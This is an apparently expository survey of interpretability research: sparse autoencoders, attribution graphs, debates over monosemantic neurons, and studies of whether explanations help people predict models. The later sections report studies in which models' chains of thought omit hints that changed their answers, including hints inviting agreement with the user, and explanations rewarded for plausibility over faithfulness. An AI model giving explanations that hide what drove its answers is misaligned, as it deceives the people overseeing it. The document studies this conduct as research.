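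The last row shows the scheme failing. A and C are the two neighbours of B, so their interference on B adds up to 0.62, above the threshold. They weaken each other to 0.19, below it. The network therefore registers B, which is absent, and misses both A and C. In Astral Codex Ten's example, a network that represents "dog" and "heart" at the same time might treat the result as "apple".

Five of the ten possible pairs fail this way, so the scheme works only if features rarely occur together. If each feature is active on 1% of inputs, independently of the others, two or more are active on about one input in 1,000, and the occasional mistake barely affects the network's performance. If each is active on 30% of inputs, two or more are active on nearly half. The scheme suits language because most topics come up rarely. For example, few sentences mention lithium, and even fewer mention both lithium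 and Alcatraz.

Superposition would also explain the cat-and-car neuron. If A points along the first neuron's axis, that neuron's value is positive for A, B and E and negative for C and D. A researcher who collected the inputs that raised its value would find three unrelated things. But neurons can have several meanings for other reasons, and even a network with random weights may contain polysemantic ones. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, stresses that superposition in large language models is still a hypothesis, and that finding polysemantic neurons does not prove it.

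### Pulling the features apart

If superposition is real, the way to read a network is to recover the directions. Researchers do this with a sparse autoencoder, a second, smaller-purpose network that they train on the values inside the first. It takes the values x from one layer, converts them into a long list of feature strengths, most of them zero, and uses the list to build a copy x′ of the original values. Training lowers this loss:

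loss = (squared difference between x and x′) + λ × (sum of the feature strengths)

The first part rewards an accurate copy, and the second, called the sparsity penalty, rewards using few features. The researcher chooses λ, which sets the balance between the two. The list has many more entries than the layer has neurons, so without the penalty there would be countless ways to build the same copy.

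Suppose an autoencoder has already learned the directions of the five features, and only A is active. It can reproduce the two neuron values perfectly with A at strength 1, or with B and E at strength 1.62 each. The penalty adds λ to the loss for the first option and 3.24λ for the second, so training favours the first, which is correct.

The same preference for short lists causes a mistake when A and C are both active, because together they produce exactly the neuron values that B would produce at strength 0.62. Listing B adds a penalty of 0.62λ, while listing A and C adds 2λ, so the autoencoder records B. The description with the smallest penalty can differ from the way the values came about. The penalty also makes copies slightly too weak. With λ at 0.1, the lowest loss for A alone comes at strength 0.95, so the copy loses some information even in the easiest case.

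In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic trained an autoencoder on a language model with a single layer of 512 neurons. They extracted more than 4,000 features, many of which people could interpret, including features for legal language, Hebrew text and DNA sequences.

In 2024 Anthropic applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a model in public use. Axios' *Anthropic scientists map a language model's brain* (2024) lists features for cities, people, chemical elements, scientific fields and parts of computer code. Related features lay close together. The Golden Gate Bridge feature, for example, was near features for Alcatraz, the Golden State Warriors and *Vertigo*, the Hitchcock film set in San Francisco.

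Anthropic's researchers also tested features by changing their strength. When they amplified the Golden Gate Bridge feature, the model mentioned the bridge even where it was irrelevant, according to Exame's *Uma nova teoria pode ajudar a decifrar o 'pensamento' da IA* (2026). This is better evidence than a list of matching texts, because it shows that the feature affects what the model writes.

Nobody knew how much of the model the features covered. Anthropic had no estimate of the total number and, according to Axios, thought that finding them all might take more computing power than training the model had. Anthropic also acknowledged that mapping the features did not explain the model's computations.

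### Readable features in a random network

An autoencoder can produce far more features than anyone could label by hand, so researchers use language models to write the labels and grade them. In one common test, a language model reads a feature's label and several passages with some words highlighted. It must pick out the passages where the highlighted words are the ones that activated the feature. A good score suggests that the label fits.

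In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested whether such scores reflect what a network has learned. They took language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights and replaced the weights with random numbers, which left networks that had learned nothing and produced gibberish. They then trained autoencoders on the original and the random networks and scored 100 features from each autoencoder. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random networks overlapped. Only a further control, in which the same word received a different random code each time it appeared, scored close to chance.

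The result makes sense because a random network still converts the same word into the same values. An autoencoder can therefore find a feature that is active on one particular word, and "the word 'lithium'" is an accurate label for it. Features from the random networks mostly depended on one or a few words at every layer. In trained networks, features in later layers depended less on particular words, as one would expect if they represented something more abstract. The gap in scores between trained and random networks was also wider in the smallest models, and Bricken's team had found a clear difference in their one-layer model. Heap and colleagues conclude that autoencoders may still find what a network has learned, but that a high average score does not show that they have.

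Two other projects tested whether the features were useful. In *AxBench* (2025), Wu, Arora and colleagues compared ways of making a language model write about a chosen concept and of detecting a concept in its internal values. Asking the model in the prompt was the best way to steer it. For detection, the autoencoders did worse than a very simple method that subtracts the average internal values for texts without the concept from the average for texts with it. A later paper, *Steering LLMs? Actually, Sparse Autoencoders Can Outperform Simple Baselines*, disputes the steering result.

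In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported disappointing results from its work on autoencoders. The team wanted to detect harmful requests from a model's internal values. A linear probe, which is a single weighted sum fitted to labelled examples, did this very well, even on kinds of request missing from its training data. Probes that used autoencoder features did worse on the new kinds. The team made autoencoder research a lower priority, and in December 2025 it argued for pursuing narrower goals with measurable results instead of trying to reverse-engineer whole networks.

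These comparisons are a little unfair to autoencoders. A probe requires someone to know what to look for and collect examples of it, while an autoencoder might reveal something nobody had thought to check, such as how a pneumonia model treats pregnant patients. That advantage is hard to measure, and autoencoders did worse in most of the tests researchers could run.

### Tracing how a model adds

A list of features does not show how one leads to another. In March 2025 Anthropic published a method for tracing these steps, the attribution graph, in *Circuit Tracing*, by Ameisen and colleagues, and applied it to its model Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* by Lindsey and colleagues. It works roughly as follows:

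1. Researchers train a substitute for the network's neurons. It consists of sparse features that read the values entering a layer and reproduce what the neurons would have passed on.
2. They run the substitute on one prompt and record which features become active.
3. For each pair of active features, they calculate how much the earlier one contributed to the later one, which is its strength multiplied by the weight that connects them.
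4. They remove the weak connections and group similar features by hand, which leaves a diagram small enough to read.
5. They suppress or amplify the features in the original model to see whether its output changes as the diagram implies.

The last step is essential because the diagram describes the substitute, which only approximates the model. The substitute is also very large. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Mechanism* trained one with 589,824 features for GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model with about 37,000 neurons.

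The best-known diagram traces how a model adds 36 and 59. The researchers found two parallel paths. One estimates the size of the answer, with features for "about 36" and "about 60" activating a feature for a sum of about 92. The other deals only with the last digits, and a feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" activates one for "ends in 5". Together they give 95. Most people would guess that the answer is stored in the model or that the model adds the way children learn at school, by adding 6 and 9 to get 15 and carrying the one. When the model is asked how it did the sum, its output also describes the school method.

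A rough estimate is enough because any ten consecutive whole numbers include exactly one that ends in 5. If the first path narrows the answer to somewhere between 88 and 97, the last digit from the second path identifies it as 95. The diagram also suggests that if the estimate is too low or too high, the answer should be wrong by exactly ten, so 85 or 105. A schoolchild who forgot to carry would get only 85, so a model of how the network works leads to slightly different predictions of what it will do than a person would get by imagining a schoolchild.

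Emmanuel Ameisen says in O'Reilly's *Generative AI in the Real World* that the features inside a language model often show it preparing several tokens (words or pieces of words) ahead. Many people have heard, correctly, that a language model predicts one token at a time, and may wrongly infer that nothing inside it concerns the rest of the sentence.

Lindsey and colleagues said that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The paper's examples come from that quarter, and even those graphs captured only part of the mechanism. Anthropic added that understanding the graph for a prompt of only tens of words could take a few hours. The 36 + 59 example is therefore good evidence that some learned procedures are readable, but it is not typical. Each graph also covers a single prompt, so this one does not show how the model adds numbers in the middle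 of a long spreadsheet.

### The cat-and-car neuron again

Autoencoders and attribution graphs both replace neurons with something supposedly easier to read. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay that the interpretability company Goodfire published on 15 October 2026, Cammarata argues that the original neurons were already readable.

He went back to the images that activated the cat-and-car neuron, looked for something they had in common, and found a V shape. A cat's face narrows from the ears to the chin, and the front of a car can have a similar pointed outline. Hindustan Times reports that the neuron also responds to foxes' faces and pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. These further examples matter because almost any two pictures have something in common, so anybody can invent a label that fits a cat and a car. A label becomes convincing when it correctly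 predicts how the neuron responds to pictures that weren't used to invent it, as "V shape" seems to do for dobermanns and snails. Cammarata says InceptionV1 has more than a hundred neurons of this general kind, each detecting a pose or outline shared by different objects.

He calls the process behind such neurons recursive generalization. During training, a neuron that detects one thing comes to detect related things, and then things related to those. One neuron in a language model detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last examples would think the neuron had two unrelated meanings. The opposite account, superposition, is that a network puts *unrelated* features together because they seldom occur at the same time.

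The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes several more cases from the essay. One neuron responded to "pr", some encoded web addresses and some Bengali. Cammarata thought he had finally found an arbitrary mixture, until he decoded the addresses and found "pr" words in them. Another neuron responds to a sense of righteousness when a cheap purchase turns out to work better than an expensive one. Cammarata writes that neurons for feelings and social cues like this are among the most common he has found.

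The righteousness neuron responds to something that has no ready name, but a clause is enough to describe it. The same is true of the neurons for blurred backgrounds in "Zoom In". If most neurons are like this, understanding a network means learning a huge number of odd but intelligible concepts.

In 2023, when Cammarata worked at OpenAI, he and his colleagues could interpret only 1.7% of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, a language model from 2019. He now estimates, from a random sample of 500 and with the help of modern AI tools, that about 70% have one main meaning. Neurons in Qwen3-32B, a much newer model, can take positive or negative values, and he counts each direction separately, as a "neuron pole". He estimates that roughly 90% of these poles have one main meaning and about 7% have two related functions, while 2–4% are still unexplained. He reports similar results for the far larger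 Kimi K3.

Cammarata also suspects that it may be easier to understand a whole network than to pick out one important part, because each neuron that researchers understand limits what its neighbours can mean, as each solved word does in a crossword. The OpenAI team that built weight-sparse models hoped to isolate a single kind of behaviour, such as deception. Cammarata thinks the concept of deception is a useful starting point, but he expects the behaviour to consist of smaller parts that nobody will recognise without studying the rest of the network.

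### What counts as one meaning

The jump from 1.7% to 70% or 90% exaggerates the progress, because the figures measure different things. Mowshowitz, who otherwise admires the essay, makes the same objection.

In *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models* (2023), Bills and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-4 read passages marked with a neuron's activity and write a short explanation of what the neuron responded to. GPT-4 then estimated the neuron's activity on other passages, using only the explanation. The explanation's score was essentially the correlation between the estimates and the real values. About 5,200 neurons, or 1.7% of those tested, had explanations that scored above 0.7, which means the explanation accounted for at least roughly half of the variation in the neuron's activity.

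A neuron can have one main meaning and still fail that test. If its main meaning accounts for 40% of the variation in its activity, and the rest is weak responses to all sorts of text, even a perfect description of that meaning can score no higher than √0.4, or 0.63. The neuron would have counted as uninterpreted in 2023 but could count as having one main meaning in 2026. GPT-4 may also have missed explanations that newer models would find, so some of the improvement may be real, but the published figures cannot show how much.

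The sample size matters less than how strict the judges were. With 500 neurons chosen at random, an estimate of 70% should be within about four percentage points of what the same judges would find in the whole model. Earlier work shows how much strictness can vary. *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)*, a summary of a 2022 experiment, reports that a person could quickly find a clear hypothesis for 35% of the neurons in an ordinary language model and 60% in one with a modified design. Nobody took the 35% to mean that networks were almost fully understood, because a plausible hypothesis is easy to find.

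Some layers of a network may also be easier to read than others. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method for charting the words that activate each neuron. The charts predicted activity well in early layers but became gradually less accurate in later ones, where more complex features are likely to be. A single percentage for a whole model can hide such differences.

Labels can be too broad even when experts assign them. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built an AI agent that designed its own experiments on parts of language models, and compared its labels with those in published research. One of the labels that differed was for an attention head, a part that brings information from earlier words to the current one. Other researchers had called it a "previous-token head". When Haklay and colleagues tried it on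 150 pieces of ordinary text, it gave most weight to the previous token only 42% of the time. The published label was based on one task and doesn't describe what the head usually does on ordinary text.

They also found a problem with letting AI systems do the labelling. The model behind their agent showed signs of having memorised at least one of the published studies, and it could guess other answers from superficial clues. An agent that agrees with the experts may therefore have learned little from its experiments. Cammarata's audit also used AI tools, so his promised technical paper will need to show how the labels were checked.

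Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the essay defines a single meaning too loosely. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* quotes his view that the work is interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". Several of the essay's examples still look polysemantic to him. The dispute risks becoming one about words. Someone who knows how the neuron developed can see how "iy" and "do it yourself" are related, but a person who needs to predict when the neuron will be active has to remember both.

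Others were more enthusiastic or more hostile. An OpenAI employee who posts as Roon suggested that people might remember the essay as a major moment in scientific history. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI for decades, replied with a parable instead of accepting the essay's conclusions, though Mowshowitz thought Yudkowsky had become very slightly less pessimistic. Dean Ball is hopeful in Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*, but he allows that Cammarata could be wrong, or could be right about neurons and wrong about the implications. He also recalls Olah's warning that much of a network may be "effectively unobservable dark matter".

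Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and the language-model audit preliminary. His employer, Goodfire, has an obvious interest in the result. It describes its mission as building AI systems by understanding them, and investors valued it at $1.25 billion in February 2026. This interest doesn't justify dismissing the findings, particularly since Cammarata is arguing against an explanation he had helped to popularise, but it is a reason to wait for other groups to label a random sample under rules fixed in advance.

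### From labels to predictions

Even correct labels for every neuron would not be enough for a person to predict accurately what a network will do. Someone who knows that a neuron detects V shapes can predict when it will be active, but not whether the network will classify a picture as a cat, because that depends on many other neurons and the weights between them.

Nanda's second objection concerns these combinations. According to Hindustan Times, he worries that a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a dangerous plan when active together with a neuron for socks. The example is fanciful, but GPT-2 XL's 307,200 neurons form about 47 billion pairs, not counting larger groups. A complete list of single-neuron labels has no entry for any of these pairs.

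Gaps in the labels also compound when an answer depends on more neurons. Suppose 90% of neurons have a reliable label and the gaps fall at random. If an answer depends on 18 neurons, the chance that all 18 have labels is 0.9¹⁸, or 15%. If four of those neurons are enough to determine the answer, the chance that all four have labels is 66%.

In one such experiment, from Cammarata's essay, Qwen3-32B answered a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Scar", the lion who kills the hero's father. When Cammarata removed a group of 18 "Lion King" neurons, the model answered "Simba", the hero. The probability of "Scar" fell to 0.24, while removing 18 random neurons from the same layers left it at 0.91. The neurons clearly matter, but Cammarata did not report how he chose the number 18 or whether fewer would have been enough.

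Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, tested similar groups in four small models. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons that strongly affected the answer. A group of 12 has 4,096 subsets, few enough to test them all.

The first study shows how researchers can mislabel neurons. A model had to choose between two cities as the capital of a country. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero cut its preference for the right city by 27%, while setting 12 random neurons to zero had almost no effect. The selected neurons also affected answers to reworded and entirely new questions. Many researchers would have concluded that these neurons held knowledge about capitals. Yavuz then replaced their values with the values they took on *other* capital questions, and the answers barely changed, because the neurons had nearly the same values whatever the question was. The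 model needed them to answer, but there was no sign that they carried information about any particular city.

The second study used questions with two steps, like the riddle. To name the killer of the main character's father in *The Lion King*, a model has to get from the film to Simba and then from Simba to Scar. Yavuz took the values of 12 neurons from a model's run on a simpler question, "Who is the main character?", and copied them into its run on the full question. The answer then began with the intermediate name, such as Simba, in 9 of 11 cases for two models and 8 of 10 for a third. Copying the values of random neurons never changed the preferred answer.

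| Result | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer begins with the intermediate name | 9 of 11 | 9 of 11 | 8 of 10 |
| Fewest neurons that change the *Lion King* answer | 4 | 8 | 7 |
| Changed answers that two separate subsets can each change | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 7 of 8 |

The full group of 12 neurons was rarely needed to change the answer. Often, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it, so a researcher who found one might report it as *the* mechanism without knowing about the other. Such pairs were more common when the model's confidence in its original answer was lower, although Yavuz noticed that pattern only after looking at the data. The groups had much weaker effects on other two-step questions. Copying in values from an unrelated question also disturbed the answers, so part of the effect was due to disruption.

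Yavuz worked alone with models of at most 1.7 billion weights and did not test Cammarata's 18 neurons. The first study used 20 capital questions, and the second analysed neurons for only 10 or 11 two-step questions in each model. But the first study's control is worth adopting in larger experiments, because a group of neurons can pass the usual comparison with random neurons even when it is unrelated to the subject it is labelled with.

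A broader search gives some idea of how often small groups of neurons account for what a model does. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) looked for groups in Llama-3.1-8B without deciding beforehand what they should do. It found thousands, for tasks such as grammatical agreement, copying, arithmetic and completing fixed phrases. On 10.3% of new prompts, groups of at most 128 neurons passed tests of being both necessary and sufficient within at least one layer. This supports the claim that some behaviour has a compact mechanism in the neurons themselves. On the remaining prompts, either no such group exists or this method did not find it.

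Yavuz's preliminary checks also produced a useful prediction without opening the networks. Before selecting any neurons, Yavuz asked each model 20 two-step questions and their separate steps. The models answered nearly all the separate steps correctly but only 11 or 12 of the combined questions as first worded. When they got one wrong, they typically stopped at the intermediate answer, for example giving "Denmark" as the capital of the country where *Hamlet* is set. Someone who had watched a model answer both steps would expect it to manage the combination, as a person would, and 20 questions were enough to correct that expectation.

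## Whether explanations help people predict a system

Few users of a trained system will test it as carefully as Yavuz did, and hardly any will look at its neurons. At best they get an explanation, such as a short lesson, a chart of the input features that mattered, or a paragraph the system wrote about its own answer. Researchers judge such explanations by simulatability, which is how well someone who has the explanation can predict the system's outputs on new inputs.

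*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) distinguishes two versions of the test. In forward simulation, a person sees an input and an explanation and predicts the output. In counterfactual simulation, the person also sees the output, then predicts what the system will do when the input changes. Forward simulation is easier to pass without understanding the system, because an explanation that ends "so the loan should be refused" states the output, which the reader can repeat. Hase, Zhang and colleagues call this leakage in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*.

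### A lesson on how a music recommender works

*Tell Me More?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2012) reports one of the most encouraging results. The researchers built an internet radio service called AuPair. Users named an artist to start a station, then adjusted it by rating songs or adding guidelines such as "strongly prefer garage rock". Almost all of the 62 participants were unfamiliar with computer science.

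Everyone had a 15-minute tutorial on the controls, and 30 randomly chosen participants had another 15 minutes on how the recommender picked songs. They learned, for example, that it treated artists as similar if people described them in similar words, and that a word counted more if it was common for one artist and rare for others. This explains why "Merseybeat" steers a station better than "oldies". Everyone then used AuPair at home for five days.

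At the start and end, participants answered six questions about which of four actions would get a particular result, such as more music by artists similar to the Beatles. Each answer scored 1 if right and −1 if wrong, and this was multiplied by a confidence rating from 1 to 4, so totals ranged from −24 to 24. The group with the extra lesson scored clearly higher both times, even when the researchers ignored confidence. The fifteen-minute lesson on the mechanism improved people's expectations of how the system would respond to them, although nobody had to predict which songs it would play.

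The group without the lesson became more confident even though its test scores did not improve significantly. On the first day, its members rated their confidence in their own account of the system at 4.5 out of 7, compared with 5.6 for the other group. By the fifth day, the ratings were nearly equal, at 5.25 and 5.3.

Neither the lesson nor participants' final scores predicted how satisfied they were with their playlists. Those whose scores improved most over the five days tended to find their adjustments more worthwhile, but the improvement accounted for only 7% of the variation in that rating.

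AuPair used machine learning to build playlists, but people had decided what it should compare and how. Kulesza and colleagues could therefore explain it accurately in 15 minutes, much as Kieras and Bovair could draw a diagram of their control panel. No one could explain as accurately why a chatbot gets one arithmetic problem right and another wrong.

### An apartment with too many bathrooms

Rudin's answer to this difficulty is to use models simple enough to show people in full. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) tested how much that helps, in four experiments with 3,800 participants. People estimated the selling prices of New York apartments with the help of a model that added up weighted features. Each participant had a model with either two features (floor area and number of bathrooms) or eight, shown either with its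 weights or as a black box. With one exception, the researchers chose apartments for which the two models made the same predictions, so differences in people's behaviour had to come from what they could see.

The first experiment had 1,250 participants, about a fifth of whom worked without a model. The others practised on ten apartments. For each of twelve new apartments, they then guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and gave their own estimate of the price.

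People who could see the transparent two-feature model guessed its predictions better than everyone else, so the model succeeded by the standard of simulatability. But they did not follow its predictions any more closely on the ten ordinary apartments, where doing so would have made their own estimates more accurate.

The last apartment tested whether participants would notice a bad prediction. It had one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The models added $350,000 per bathroom, so they greatly overvalued it at $1.5 million. Participants who could see the per-bathroom figure were in the best position to notice the problem, but their estimates stayed closer to the model's price than those of participants with a black-box model. The group that could see inside the two-feature model gave an average estimate of $1.48 million. A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices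 divided by ten, had similar results.

The researchers suspected that people overlooked the odd layout because the weights gave them too much to look at. People who had just guessed the model's price correctly may also have stuck to that price. In the third experiment, participants estimated every price before they saw the model, and those with a transparent model were no worse at catching the mistake. When the fourth experiment left out the guessing step, the disadvantage returned, except among participants who saw a message pointing out that the apartment was unusual. A fairly simple warning can therefore keep transparency from making people less alert.

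These experiments show a limit of simulatability as a measure. To catch a mistake, a person has to know what the model will predict and have an independent idea of the right answer. Someone who correctly expects the model to price a tiny apartment at $1.5 million still has to doubt that the apartment is worth that much. An explanation can improve people's predictions of a system's outputs without helping them find its error boundary, the line between the inputs it handles correctly and those it gets wrong. Estate agents might have done better than these participants, who were members of the public, because agents know what a third bathroom is worth.

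Showing people more of a model can also make it harder to predict. In one experiment, participants who could see all eight of a model's weights were worse at guessing its predictions than the other groups, including those who saw no weights.

### Heat maps and charts

A deep network that classifies photographs has too many weights to display, so developers often use a saliency map, a heat map laid over the photograph to show which pixels mattered. The simplest kind highlights the pixels that would most change the score for "horse" if they were individually made slightly brighter. Lapuschkin's team used a related technique on the horse classifier.

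Julius Adebayo and colleagues showed in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) that a saliency map can look convincing even if it has little to do with what the network learned. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, starting nearest the output, and drew the maps again. A map that reflects what the network has learned should change drastically. Some kinds of map did, but others, including guided backpropagation, barely changed when the later layers became random.

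The maps that failed mostly traced the outlines of objects. A simple program that finds edges would draw similar pictures, yet anyone who sees the outline of a bird light up will naturally think the network recognised the bird by its shape. Heap and colleagues later found much the same problem with feature labels in language models. Adebayo's test measures only whether a map depends on the network, so a map can pass without helping anyone predict the next classification.

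Other tools produce charts of how much each feature contributed to an output. Two popular ones, LIME and SHAP, use only the model's inputs and outputs, as Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Interpreting Agentic Systems*. LIME makes many slightly altered copies of an input, records how the model responds to each, and fits a simple model to the results. The simple model is meant to be accurate only for inputs close to the original.

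Even specialists misread these charts. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Harmanpreet Kaur and colleagues observed 11 data scientists at work and surveyed 197 more about two tools, SHAP and one that draws the graphs of additive models like Caruana's. According to a summary by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, the data scientists trusted the tools too much and misused them. Few could accurately describe what the charts displayed. Caruana's asthma graph was useful because a reader who knew medicine questioned it, but Kaur's results suggest that many readers would have taken it as confirmation that the model worked.

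### Asking a model to explain itself

Language models can explain their answers in ordinary sentences, which need no training to read. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, measured whether these explanations give people an accurate mental model. Their method, counterfactual simulatability, is easiest to follow with one of their own questions:

1. The researchers asked GPT-4 whether it is hard to get a BLT, a bacon sandwich, in Casablanca. It answered yes, and explained that Morocco is a mostly Muslim country where people seldom eat pork, and that bacon is pork.
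2. A language model wrote related questions that the explanation seemed to settle, such as whether it is hard to find pork belly in Casablanca.
3. People read the explanation and worked out how GPT-4 should answer each new question. Here they would expect another yes. If the explanation did not imply an answer, the researchers dropped the question.
4. The researchers put the new questions to GPT-4. It answered no to the one about pork belly, which contradicted its own explanation.
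5. They calculated the explanation's precision, the share of the remaining questions on which people's expectations matched the model's answers.

They also scored each explanation for generality, which is higher when the explanation settles a wider variety of questions. For example, "Humans do not eat meat" applies to more kinds of questions than "Muslims do not eat pork".

Explanations from GPT-4 and its predecessor, GPT-3.5, had a precision of about 80% on yes-or-no questions, where random guessing gives 50%. Precision was similar whether a model wrote its reasoning before the answer or justified the answer afterwards. To check that the measure could identify bad explanations, the researchers made a model argue for the answer it had not chosen, and precision fell from 83% to 38%.

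About one expectation in five was therefore wrong, even though the researchers had kept only questions that the explanation appeared to settle. The 80% does not measure how much the explanations helped, because Chen and colleagues did not test how well people predicted without them. Someone who knew only that GPT-4 had answered yes to the first question might have predicted many of the later answers too. Judging whether an explanation settled a question was also partly subjective. Some annotators thought that an explanation comparing the lifespans of monkeys and humans also settled whether turtles outlive sharks, because it contained a method, while others disagreed.

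### Why a convincing explanation can be wrong about the model

An explanation is plausible if people find it accurate and coherent, and faithful if it identifies what actually produced the output. The BLT explanation is plausible because its claim about Morocco is true, but GPT-4 evidently did not apply the same reasoning to pork belly. An explanation can also be faithful but implausible. Suppose a model's output is that eagles can fly, with the explanation that all birds can, and its next output is that penguins can fly too. A reader would rate the explanation poorly because it is false, but could use it to correctly predict the model's mistake about penguins.

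Chen and colleagues found no correlation between how plausible people thought an explanation was and how precisely it predicted the model's behavior. One likely reason is that language models learn to explain from text in which people justify human decisions, and developers then train them on people's ratings of their answers. Raters can check whether an explanation is true and well argued but cannot see what produced the answer, so they reward plausible explanations whether or not they are faithful.

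A slide by Chen and colleagues gives the example of a model that rejects a 28-year-old woman who has applied for a job as a software engineer and has limited skill in two programming languages. The reason might be her limited skill or her sex. Raters would approve of the first explanation and be appalled by the second, so training on their ratings would favour the first even if the second were true. Changing one fact about the applicant at a time would test the explanation. If the model accepts a man with the same skills, limited skill was not the whole reason for the rejection.

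The gap can arise without any intention to mislead. When the model added 36 and 59, its explanation described the school method, which it had not used, presumably because that is how people describe addition. A faithful explanation can also fail to be useful. Chen and colleagues point out that a complete printout of a model's weights is perfectly faithful, but no one could predict anything from it.

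### Hints that models use without mentioning them

Before answering, many newer models write out a chain of thought, a series of steps towards the answer. Readers can easily take this for a record of how the model reached its answer. Researchers test whether that record is accurate by planting a hint in a multiple-choice question, such as a remark that a professor favours answer B. If the model changes its answer to B, the hint influenced it, and an accurate chain of thought would mention the hint.

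Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, compared models trained to reason at length with ordinary ones. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, described the hint's influence in 59% of such cases, and DeepSeek's ordinary model did so in 7%. *Lie to Me* (2026) tested newer reasoning models with five types of hint that could be judged this way. On average, the worst model acknowledged the hint 39.8% of the time and the best 74.6%.

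How often models acknowledged a hint depended heavily on the kind of hint. Across models, the rate averaged about 74% for hints about how a grader would mark the answer, but only 34% for hints that pressed the model to be consistent. One model, Qwen3.5-27B, acknowledged 96% of the grader hints but only 24% of the hints that invited it to agree with the user. Someone who had seen it acknowledge a grader hint might reasonably expect it to acknowledge a hint to agree with the user, but it usually didn't.

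When a chain of thought leaves out the hint, a reader will expect the model to give the same answer without the hint. That prediction is wrong in the cases the researchers counted, because they included only those in which the hint changed the answer. Chua and Evans caution that they measured only one aspect of faithfulness. A chain of thought that leaves out the influence of a professor's opinion may still accurately describe how the model weighed a patient's symptoms.

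### Evidence that self-explanations help

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, object that hint tests measure a weakness that should disappear as models improve, because a better model will not be swayed by the hint. They wanted to measure what explanations reveal as well as what they leave out, and to include the comparison that Chen's study lacked.

Researchers gave 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, short descriptions of people or situations. They asked for a yes-or-no judgement on each, such as whether a patient had heart disease or an employee would leave soon, and an explanation. For each case, they then found a similar one in the same dataset that differed in at most two features, such as age and blood pressure. Five other AI models predicted each original model's judgement of the second case, once with that model's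 explanation of the first case and once without it.

The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictors were right 80% of the time without explanations and 86% with them, for example, the gain would be 6/20, or 30%.

Explanations from all 18 models improved the predictions, reducing the predictors' mistakes by 11% to 37%. Accuracy rose by about 4 to 11 percentage points. The result also held when the researchers changed the predictors, the wording of the prompts and how far the new cases differed from the originals.

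Perfect scores were impossible because models sometimes give different answers to the same question. For Qwen3-32B, the researchers estimated that even a predictor that always chose the model's most likely answer would achieve a gain of 78%. The actual gain was 36%, so inconsistency accounts for less than half of the shortfall.

The gain from explanations varied widely by subject, from 6% for moral dilemmas to 43% for judgements about diabetes. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and swerving into four women. It let the car go straight on, and its explanation was that it avoided taking active measures when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved, although anyone who believed the explanation would have predicted that it would let the car go straight on again.

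Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if it leads all five predictors to the wrong answer. This happened in about 15% of cases for the smallest models and 6% to 9% for the leading ones. Someone who uses self-explanations will therefore predict better on average but will sometimes be badly misled, with no obvious warning. In tasks such as predicting income, the misleading cases were linked more to education and occupation than to race or sex. This suggests that the models had trouble describing how they used the most relevant facts and were not simply hiding a bias.

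The researchers also replaced each explanation with one written by a different model that had given the same answer. The gains fell by about 2 to 4 percentage points, even when the other model was stronger. They conclude that models have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack. But this self-knowledge seems to account for only a small part of the benefit, because the other model's explanations helped nearly as much.

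### Predicting surprising behaviour

The cases in that experiment were tidy lists of features, and an explanation could simply name the ones that mattered. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, used the odd things models do in ordinary conversations. A user had asked Google's Gemma 3 to explain some code containing this function:

randomNum(max, min) = a random whole number from 0 to max − 1, plus min

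With the inputs 10 and 2, the code returns a number from 2 to 11. Gemma usually described the range as 2 to 9, and made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the mistake in 1 of 30 attempts. The original names apparently caused the mistake, and they might also mislead a hurried programmer.

The researchers automated this process and collected thousands of such investigations. They then gave the AI model Claude Opus 4.8 the original conversation and a proposed change to it, and asked whether the change would affect the behaviour. In some trials, Opus 4.8 could also use one of three tools that describe what is active inside the network. One was the sparse autoencoder, and the other two give their descriptions in sentences.

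None of the tools improved the predictions. Two other leading models did no better with them, and an overnight search for more effective settings didn't help either. The researchers had helped develop the two tools that use sentences, which makes the negative result more credible.

The tools usually detected both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but they hardly ever connected the two. One tool explicitly named a feature of the prompt as the cause of the behaviour for only 0.6% of the changes that had an effect. A person told that a network represents "maximum", "minimum" and "range" still has to guess whether new names would fix the error, and could make the same guess from the code alone.

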